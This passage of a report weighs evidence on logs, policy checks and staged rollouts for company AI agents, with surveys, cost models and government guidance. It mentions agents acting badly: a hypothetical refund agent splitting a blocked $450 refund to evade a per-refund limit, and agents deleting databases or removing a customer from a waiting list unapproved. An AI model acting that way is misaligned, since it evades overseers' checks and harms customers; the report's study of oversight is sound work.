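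Year-to-year changes are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) stresses that, of six governance controls that IBM measured in both 2025 and 2026, five became less common. Companies may be neglecting these controls, or the controls may be working, since IBM's sample excludes companies that avoid a breach.

IBM sells data security and access software, and it recommends strict controls on what agents can reach. Even if the ratio of 7.7 were right, it would apply only to access controls and attacks on AI systems. It wouldn't cover decision logs, which don't restrict access, or incidents where an agent deletes a database with permissions it already has, which aren't attacks on the AI system.

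BCG's survey includes logging and guardrails on actions, but only as part of a list of ten controls. Among practitioners with at least seven of these controls, between 18% and 29% reported a significant impact, depending on the type of threat. Among those with three or fewer, the range was 30% to 46%. The first group had only 18 practitioners and the second had 26, so a few different answers could remove much of the gap. The list also includes insurance and formal governance, and companies that do everything on it probably differ in many other ways.

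### How better logs can hide an improvement

All these comparisons count only the incidents that companies know about, so a control that helps companies notice more incidents can make their record look worse. Suppose 1,000 companies have neither good logs nor policy checks, and another 1,000 have both. The controls cut the share of companies with an incident from 20% to 10%, but the logs raise the share of incidents that companies detect from 40% to 80%. If each affected company has one incident, both groups would count 80 incidents, although the group with controls had half as many.

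| | Without the controls | With the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with an incident | 200 | 100 |
| Share detected | 40% | 80% |
| Companies that report an incident | 80 | 80 |

Companies with and without the controls both report an incident rate of 8%, so a survey would show no benefit, even though the controls prevented incidents at 100 companies. If the controls had prevented nothing, the companies that had them would have reported 16%, and in a survey the controls would appear to double the risk.

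The example's detection rates are invented, but low rates are plausible. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, only 16% of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to AI agents. TechInformed writes that just over a third of respondents in EMA's survey reported no *known* out-of-scope action. OpenAI didn't discover the Medicare portal breach until August 2026, so it would have left the breach out of any survey it answered in June or July.

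Detection bias can make controls look more or less effective than they are. If companies with tight access also keep better logs, they find a larger share of their incidents, and Teleport's figures understate the benefit of least privilege. To correct for the bias, a researcher has to know what share of its incidents each group detects. One way to measure this is to plant harmless test incidents and count how many each company notices.

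### Sellers as sponsors

Each survey found a problem that its sponsor's product addresses. Cequence, whose product checks agents' actions as they happen, found that few companies run such checks. Teleport, whose product manages access, found that access predicts incidents. *Agents Without Guardrails* (Dasher, 2026), a Cequence article, moves directly from EMA's results to the company's own gateway.

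The numbers may still be accurate, since EMA, Censuswide and Eleven Market Research are separate firms and some of the gaps appear in several surveys. But a sponsor can choose what to ask and which comparisons to highlight, and it has little reason to publish a survey in which its type of product made no difference. The figures on missing controls are probably more reliable than the comparisons of incident rates, because a respondent can more easily check whether a log exists than count incidents that nobody recorded.

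### Has anyone made a controlled comparison?

In March 2026 Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, said no large long-term studies had compared incident rates at organisations with specific technical controls and at those with broader governance. He called agent security "too nascent for that kind of controlled comparison" in Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*. He still expects technical controls to help, because in ordinary cybersecurity multi-factor login (which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) reduced breaches in ways that policy statements did not. Koyejo co-founded Virtue AI, which has published a case study on applying such controls at a financial firm. He would benefit from evidence that the controls work, which makes his admission that it is missing more credible.

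Nobody appears to have published such a comparison since. Researchers have mostly continued to test their own systems on invented cases. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), for example, reports tests of a policy system for company agents on 60,000 synthetic cases. Like laboratory tests of other rule-based checks, these can show whether a system blocks a given action, but not whether companies that install it have fewer incidents.

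*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) compared 480 real AI incidents from 2020 to 2026 with duties in the EU's AI Act, the GDPR and an American risk framework. Compliance with the AI Act was 17 times higher when the organisation had detected the incident itself. The researchers warn that selection bias could explain this. Organisations that monitor their systems closely are likely to be better at meeting their other duties too. Because the study includes only cases where an incident occurred, it can't show whether monitoring prevented any.

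### What insurers know

Insurers could answer this question better than survey firms. They know which companies they cover, including those that never make a claim. They can ask about controls before an incident, and they investigate losses before paying.

Insurers have little data on AI losses so far. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that AI is second in Allianz's annual ranking of business risks but outside the top 20 in claims data. Many AI losses are recorded under other headings, such as cyber or product liability, and most insurers aren't yet set up to track them. Allianz is building a system that classifies claims by the cause of the loss. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* also reports that historical claims data on losses caused by AI is relatively scarce. Damage that an agent causes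 using authorised access may not trigger a traditional cyber policy.

Insurers have much more data on cyber losses in general. Coalition, which insures more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries, reported that its claims rate rose by 3% to 1.54% in 2025, while the average loss fell by 19% to $116,000. The average loss per policyholder therefore fell by about 17%. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports that Coalition credited better security practices and faster responses. These may well have helped, but attackers' methods and demands also change from year to year. Comparing policyholders with and without a particular practice would provide better evidence.

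At Coalition's claims rate of 1.54%, an insurer would have to follow about 3,000 policyholders with a control and 3,000 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that the control halves the rate. If agents caused only a tenth of the claims, the insurer would need about 30,000 policyholders in each group. A large insurer might manage this, but only if it recorded each policyholder's controls in the same way and labelled claims that involved agents.

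Counting claims could also miss the main benefit of some controls. The *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) from Resilience, another cyber insurer, argues that how well a company contains an incident matters far more than how often attackers try. A log that helps a company stop an agent after ten bad refunds instead of 1,000 wouldn't change the number of incidents, but it would greatly reduce the loss.

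### What ordinary cybersecurity controls have achieved

Researchers have measured the effect of some older controls, and the results vary widely. Meyer and colleagues studied Microsoft business accounts in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023) and estimated that multi-factor login cut the risk of a takeover by about 99%. Staff training had a much smaller effect in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), a randomised trial by Ho and colleagues with more than 19,500 employees of an American health system. Over eight months, trained employees' failure rate on simulated phishing emails was only 1.7% lower than that of untrained employees.

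In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2023), Woods and Seymour reviewed the evidence on many controls. The most effective were limiting which systems are exposed to the internet and installing security updates promptly. Multi-factor login protected individual accounts well but was less effective across organisations that applied it inconsistently. They concluded that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has the control.

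The same is probably true of policy checks. The hypothetical shop could truthfully tell a surveyor that it checks every refund before issuing it, even though its agent could still pay out $450 in three parts. A yes-or-no question would group that shop with one that limits the total refunded per order, making policy checks look less effective than a well-written check is.

### A study that could measure the effect

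A staggered rollout could measure what policy checks achieve without permanently denying them to anyone. Suppose that a company that sells gateways has 400 customers willing to take part. Its researchers could proceed as follows:

1. They install the same logging at all 400 companies and leave it unchanged throughout the study. The policy engines evaluate every call, but at first they only record their decisions.
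2. They divide the companies into four groups by lot.
3. They turn on blocking in one more group each quarter.
4. Reviewers who don't know which companies had blocking turned on count the harmful actions that took effect. They use a definition fixed in advance, and they also look at payment ledgers and customer complaints, in case an agent bypassed the gateway.

| Group | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
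|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Record | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| B | Record | Record | Block | Block | Block |
| C | Record | Record | Record | Block | Block |
| D | Record | Record | Record | Record | Block |

In quarter 3, for instance, the researchers can compare groups A and B with groups C and D. A new model or a wave of attacks during that quarter would affect all four. A simple model for the whole study is

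y(g,t) = a(g) + b(t) + e·x(g,t)

where y is the share of companies in group g with a harmful action in quarter t, a captures lasting differences between groups, and b captures changes that affect everyone in that quarter. The value of x is 1 if blocking is on and 0 if it isn't, so e is the estimated effect of blocking.

Because the researchers assign companies to groups by drawing lots, large companies or banks are unlikely to be concentrated in one group, and a company that has just had an incident can't respond by adopting the check early. Using the same logging at every company keeps the detection of incidents roughly equal across groups. Reviewers would not count blocked attempts as incidents. The study should also track how many legitimate tasks the agents complete.

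The study would be large enough to detect a substantial effect. If 20% of companies have a harmful incident each year and blocking halves that rate, a simple comparison needs about 200 companies in each group for a year. The schedule above provides the equivalent of 250 per group, although repeated measurements of the same company add less information than new companies. Volunteers may be more careful than other customers, so the effect elsewhere could differ. Outside researchers should publish the plan in advance and analyse the results, because the seller would have an interest in the outcome.

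This design measures the effect of blocking, not logging. To study logging, researchers would have to vary the logs while counting incidents by another method, such as independent audits of both groups.

The shop could run a smaller version by itself by applying the rule on totals to a random half of its orders and having staff review the refunds on both halves. If 2% of refunds are improper and the rule halves that, about 2,300 reviewed refunds in each half would probably be enough to detect the difference. At 1,000 refunds a day, the shop would have them within a week. But the test would almost certainly not capture an accident that happens once in several years, such as the deletion of a live database. Only a study of many companies could measure whether the controls prevent such accidents.

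## Should the controls come before wider deployment or follow it?

A company has to decide whether to delay wider deployment until it has decision logs and policy checks, without knowing how many incidents they would prevent. Policy checks take much more work than logs. The hypothetical shop could probably start logging its refund agent's calls within days, but it might need months to write rules that stop split refunds and still let honest claims through. The shop can put some controls in place before launch and add others later, and most of the disagreement is about which ones need to come first.

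### The case for controls first

Some actions taken by AI agents can't be undone. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, described an agent that completed its user's task by removing another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't reverse it.

This is a good reason to hold back particular powers, such as deleting records or emailing personal data. It is a weaker reason to hold back the whole agent, because the shop can correct or absorb a mistaken $50 refund.

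Missing evidence is permanent too, because adding a field to the log doesn't fill it in for older records. If the shop starts logging in its fifth month, it can't explain a refusal from its second. A company doesn't know which fields it will need until the first disputes arise, so it has reason to record more at the start, within the limits of privacy law, and improve the format later, rather than wait. Few people, for example, would think in advance of a field that links a retry to an earlier refusal.

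Outsiders also bear part of the loss. The customer who lost a place on the waiting list had no say in whether somebody else used an agent. A company that keeps all the earnings and pays for only some of the damage will tend to launch too early from everyone else's point of view. The usual remedy is legal liability, and Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at Illumio, told Zorz that regulators and courts have consistently held companies responsible for the agents they deploy. But liability works only if the injured person finds out and can prove what happened, which is difficult when the company kept no log.

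Nandakumara's own argument for acting early is that companies plan to restrict a new agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". They delay because they find it hard to define what the agent may do and don't want to disrupt a workflow that people find useful. This is plausible, because restricting an agent after launch takes away something that staff already rely on.

However, Nandakumara doesn't say how often companies add the controls they postponed, and Illumio sells restrictions of this kind. Most respondents in its survey had deployed AI tools before the right safeguards were in place, but some of them may have added the safeguards since. Companies do sometimes add controls later, though Replit, Railway, Amazon and OpenAI tightened theirs only after the incidents described earlier.

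### The case for deploying first

If it is hard to define what a new agent may do, rules written before launch will often be wrong. For example, the shop limited each refund to $200, but someone who had never watched an agent split a refund could easily fail to think of limiting the total per order. Cautious officials accept part of this argument. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, acknowledges that agents' unpredictability makes it difficult to assess security risks fully before deployment.

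A company can still learn a good deal before it risks customers' money. The shop could run the agent on last year's refund requests, using a copy of the payment system, and compare its proposals with what staff decided. Some rules can be set without observing the agent at all, such as one that stops a refund agent from deleting the order database.

Early rules can also block useful work, as some policies did in Palumbo and colleagues' tests. Staff who find the official agent slow or useless may build their own, and the company then can't log or check what those agents do. In AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), 21.1% of respondents didn't know whether employees were using unsanctioned tools to create agents, though that figure doesn't show that delay or strict rules cause such use. Some rules can also improve the work, since agents did better on some customer-service tasks when a policy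 engine blocked their mistakes.

Existing security tools cover part of the risk. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals that Zeltser ran with Sounil Yu. Their organisations most often protected AI with general-purpose tools they already had, and least often with products made for AI. Zeltser thinks it makes sense to turn to existing tools first. The shop's payment system may already block refunds larger than the customer's payment, and its databases should already have backups.

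The main objection also comes from the same survey. Dedicated controls were least common for three things agents need to work: the software that connects the model to its tools, the data that flows through the agent, and the credentials it acts with. Respondents most often named the data and the credentials as their biggest worry. Something without a dedicated control may still be protected, but an ordinary access system will accept a valid request from an agent with a valid key. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which an attacker uses a purchasing agent's broad access to approve payments. The audit log looks legitimate because the agent's identity is genuine.

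Zeltser's article links to a catalogue of AI security products, although a finding that few organisations rely on them hardly helps the sellers.

Tianyi Jiang, AvePoint's chief executive, argues for building controls alongside deployment. He writes that the way forward is "not to slow AI innovation" but to strengthen readiness so that it can grow safely. AvePoint sells software for governing and protecting company data, so it benefits both when customers adopt AI quickly and when they buy more controls. Jiang's advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle what a company should do if the controls aren't ready by the launch date. None of these people argues for leaving the controls out altogether.

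### What does a delay cost?

Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that 86% of organisations had delayed deploying agents, by an average of 5.92 months, because of data security or data management risks. AvePoint commissioned the survey, which covered 750 people responsible for information management, data security or AI programmes.

The average measures how long organisations waited, not how long it takes to build a log or a policy check. Some may have spent the time cleaning up old files or waiting for a budget. In the same survey, 86.9% had delayed generative AI assistants, by an average of 5.88 months. Assistants mostly produce text for people to use, so their delay, which was almost the same length, probably had little to do with checks on an agent's actions. AvePoint takes the similarity as evidence that data readiness is the real obstacle, but respondents may just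 have given much the same answer to two similar questions.

Waiting didn't guarantee safety either. AvePoint reports that 88.4% of organisations had at least one security breach due to agents in the past 12 months. If 86% delayed, at least 74% must have both delayed and had a breach. That doesn't show the delays were useless, because a breach during a trial may have caused the delay. AvePoint also defines a breach broadly, including cases where poor logging hindered an investigation.

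Delaying deployment until the controls are in place still leaves organisations less time to earn a return. In the survey, 86.3% of organisations wanted a return on their AI investments within 12 months, and a six-month delay uses up half that time.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose an agent earns a company $50,000 a month and causes expected losses of $20,000 a month. The company needs four months to build the controls. If it launches now and builds them meanwhile, it gains four months of net earnings:

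4 × ($50,000 − $20,000) = $120,000

This assumes that the company does finish the controls. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that it never builds them after an early launch, and that they would have prevented 80% of the losses over the following 24 months. The expected cost of launching first is then

0.5 × 0.8 × $20,000 × 24 = $192,000

So the company should expect to be $72,000 better off if it builds the controls first. In general, the advantage of launching first is

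A = m(b − l) − q·r·l·T

where m is the number of months that the controls take, b is the monthly earnings, l is the monthly losses, q is the chance that the company never builds the controls, r is the share of losses they would prevent, and T is the number of months over which they would have done so. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Gain from launching early | Expected cost of missing controls | Better order |
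|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120,000 | $192,000 | Controls first, by $72,000 |
| 25% chance of never building them | $120,000 | $96,000 | Launch first, by $24,000 |
| Controls prevent 40% of losses | $120,000 | $96,000 | Launch first, by $24,000 |
| Controls take six months | $180,000 | $192,000 | Controls first, by $12,000 |
| Controls also cut earnings by 20% | $120,000 | $72,000 | Launch first, by $48,000 |

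Whether the controls should come before wider deployment depends heavily on the chance that the company never builds them. The two orders come out equal when that chance is about 31%. Nandakumara's "rarely" suggests a much higher chance, but it is one person's impression. A company could make a better estimate by listing its last 20 temporary exceptions to its security rules and counting how many it closed on time.

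The model also uses average losses, which can hide ruinous ones. Expected losses of $20,000 a month could mean many small bad refunds, or a 1% chance each month of losing $2 million. In the second case, the chance of at least one such loss is about 4% over four months and 25% over 28 months. A company that couldn't survive a $2 million loss shouldn't treat the two cases as equal.

Losses to outsiders can also reverse the order. If customers bear half of the $20,000 monthly loss and the company never compensates them, the company counts only $10,000 a month. On that count it would gain $64,000 by launching first, but the company and its customers together would lose $72,000.

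Other factors missing from the model favour an early launch. One is the cost of building the controls, which a company saves if it never builds them. If that cost is above $144,000, launching first is again the better choice, at least for the company. The model also leaves out what the company learns from real use, which could improve the eventual rules.

### Log first, then watch, then block

The company doesn't have to choose one order for everything. In a staged rollout it does roughly the following:

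1. It logs every proposed and executed action from the first day.
2. It enforces rules at once on actions that nobody can reverse, even if the rules are crude and send too many cases to a person.
3. It runs the other rules in record-only mode, in which the policy engine evaluates each call and logs its decision but the gateway lets the call through.
4. It turns on blocking for each of these rules when the results are good enough.
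5. It gives the agent more authority when the agent meets criteria that the company wrote down beforehand.

Suppose the shop runs its rule on totals in record-only mode for three weeks. The agent issues 21,000 refunds, and the rule flags 630 of them. Staff review a random 100 of these and find that 60 were fine, mostly large orders with several faulty items. If the rule had refused every flagged refund, it would have turned away about 380 customers with good claims. If it had sent them to a manager instead, the manager would have had about 30 to review each day. The shop can now choose manager review with some confidence. The log needs to mark these decisions as not enforced, or an auditor could mistake them for refusals that the agent got around.

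Record-only mode can't show how an agent will respond to being blocked. If the original refund rule had been in that mode, the gateway would have logged a violation for the $450 refund and then paid it, so the agent would have had no reason to split it. The shop should therefore watch the agent most closely in the first weeks after it turns blocking on, when the work may seem finished.

The mode also protects nobody while it runs, which is why it doesn't suit irreversible actions.

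#### Criteria for giving the agent more authority

The shop's plan might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Rules enforced | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund under $50 for items that the warehouse has scanned | No refunds to other accounts, no messages with other customers' details | At most 1% of 1,000 reviewed refunds were improper, and every payment has a log entry |
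| 2 | Refund orders up to a total of $200 | The same, plus the rule on totals | Managers reject at least 90% of planted false requests |
| 3 | Propose larger refunds for a manager to approve | The same | None: a person keeps this decision |

The amount of evidence needed to remove an approval step should depend on the possible loss. If staff review n actions and find nothing wrong, the true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as about 3/n. After 300 clean refunds, it could be 1%, or ten bad refunds a day at the shop's volume. That may be tolerable for $50 refunds. For deleting live databases, even after 3,000 clean deletions the rate could still be one disastrous deletion in every 1,000, so no realistic trial could justify removing the approval step.

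#### A company that sorted its actions

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how Dayos, which sells a platform for automating office work, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. Before launch, the company scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

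About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, went into the lowest tier. The agent proposes a fix and the user who filed the ticket confirms it, with no engineer involved. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent doesn't handle the last 10%, which includes security changes and releases of new software. Dayos plans to reconsider some of these exclusions as safeguards improve.

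The replacement took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, so a six-month delay would have cost about $60,000. The 45 days may not include the risk assessment, but the case suggests that sorting actions by risk needn't take half a year, at least for a company whose business is building such agents. The case comes from Dayos itself, and IMDA's account gives no error rates.

#### What staging concedes

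Staged deployment begins with the two controls that have the strongest case for coming first, the log and early limits on irreversible actions. It also gives supporters of early deployment an agent that produces returns immediately, with most of its rules based on how it behaves in real use.

Staging can also do well on the invented numbers. Suppose that the low-risk actions bring in 60% of the earnings and cause 10% of the losses. In the first four months, the agent nets 4 × ($30,000 − $2,000) = $112,000, nearly as much as the $120,000 from a full launch. Finishing the controls then adds the remaining earnings and raises the monthly net from $28,000 to $46,000. After a full launch, finishing the controls would bring only $16,000 a month in avoided losses, which managers are less likely to notice. So staging gives the company a stronger motive to finish. But if the low-risk actions brought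 in only 20% of the earnings, the agent would net just $32,000 in those four months, and the pressure to launch fully before the controls were finished would be much greater.

### What governments advise

Official guidance from several countries supports some version of staging, with the basic controls in place before launch.

| Guidance | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance from six agencies in five countries | Least privilege, credentials that expire, tested plans for incidents | More access and autonomy in phases, or less after failures |
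| IMDA's framework | Assess and limit the risks, test the agent | Gradual rollout with continuous monitoring |

The joint guidance, which the American cyber security agency CISA co-wrote and announced on 1 May (CISA, 2026), is the stricter of the two. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and call strong governance, monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites". They also recommend human approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records, so they evidently expect some organisations to go beyond low-risk tasks.

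The agencies put only some of the controls before launch. Their appendix of pre-implementation steps is mostly ordinary security work, such as limiting access and planning for attacks. They list comprehensive logging, on by default, under developing agents, and a central policy check on each request under operating them. An agent's developer therefore has to build in the log, but a company could follow the whole appendix and still launch without a policy engine. In a blog post carried by New Business, the British agency summarises the advice as starting small and applying established controls from the outset.

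Singapore's IMDA launched its agentic AI framework in January 2026 and updated it in June. It recommends a gradual rollout because organisations can't anticipate every risk. Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which summarises the original version, explains that this can mean starting with certain users or features. IMDA wants people to approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, but accepts that they can't continuously oversee everything when there are many agents. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says the framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for their agents.

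The Australian Signals Directorate recommends the same order even in cyber defence, where a slow response can be dangerous. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports the agency's advice that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance measures mature. The agency's July notice (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) suggests logging agents' actions and having a way to halt them.

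The agencies describe the standards relevant to agents as immature, and their joint guidance refers organisations to general documents from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One of these, *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), predates today's agents but supports record-only mode. It suggests that administrators may want to run new access policies in an observation mode at first, because few policy sets are complete at the first attempt.

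The guidance rests on expert judgement. The six agencies illustrate their advice with hypothetical scenarios and don't compare companies that added controls before wider deployment with those that added them afterwards. They also give no threshold for when an agent should get more autonomy. A security agency has to deal with breaches and earns nothing from a shop's refund agent, so it has little to lose by being cautious. IMDA's job includes developing Singapore's digital industry, and more than 60 companies gave feedback on its framework, which may explain why IMDA is more relaxed about what agents may do.

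### How staging can fail

Record-only mode can become permanent because the rule is already in place, the reports look reassuring, and nobody wants to turn on blocking and risk stopping a genuine refund. To avoid this, the shop can give each rule a date on which blocking starts automatically unless a named manager postpones it and writes down why.

A company can also misjudge what is reversible. Dayos classes password resets and access requests as fully reversible, and an engineer can cancel either in a minute. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, the impostor may read confidential files before anyone notices, and cancelling the reset doesn't undo that. Asking the user to confirm doesn't help, because the impostor would confirm. A reviewer checks only a sample of these tickets, and only occasionally, so automating them is safe only if another system has verified the requester's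 identity.

Companies may relax the criteria under pressure. Zorz reports that 70% of respondents to Illumio's survey said they now let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. The survey doesn't show whether this happened because the agents met written criteria, as intended in a staged rollout, or because managers simply got used to them, which is the gradual loosening that Nandakumara warns about.

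A new model can make the old evidence out of date. The shop may have reviewed 1,000 refunds from one version of its agent, but the next version could interpret customers' claims or react to blocks differently. The shop could move each new version back to the first stage for a week. A company that changes models every few months would have to repeat that week often, so it needs a set of recorded cases that it can rerun quickly.

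Finally, somebody has to decide when the agent moves up a stage. One in eight of Zeltser's respondents said their organisation hadn't established who was accountable for AI security decisions. This group was small, but its members were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as respondents whose head of security was accountable. Nandakumara would hold the business leader who approved the agent accountable for its results, and the head of security responsible for what it can access and how quickly the company can stop it. Under that division, the manager whose budget gains from the agent shouldn't be able to widen its access alone.
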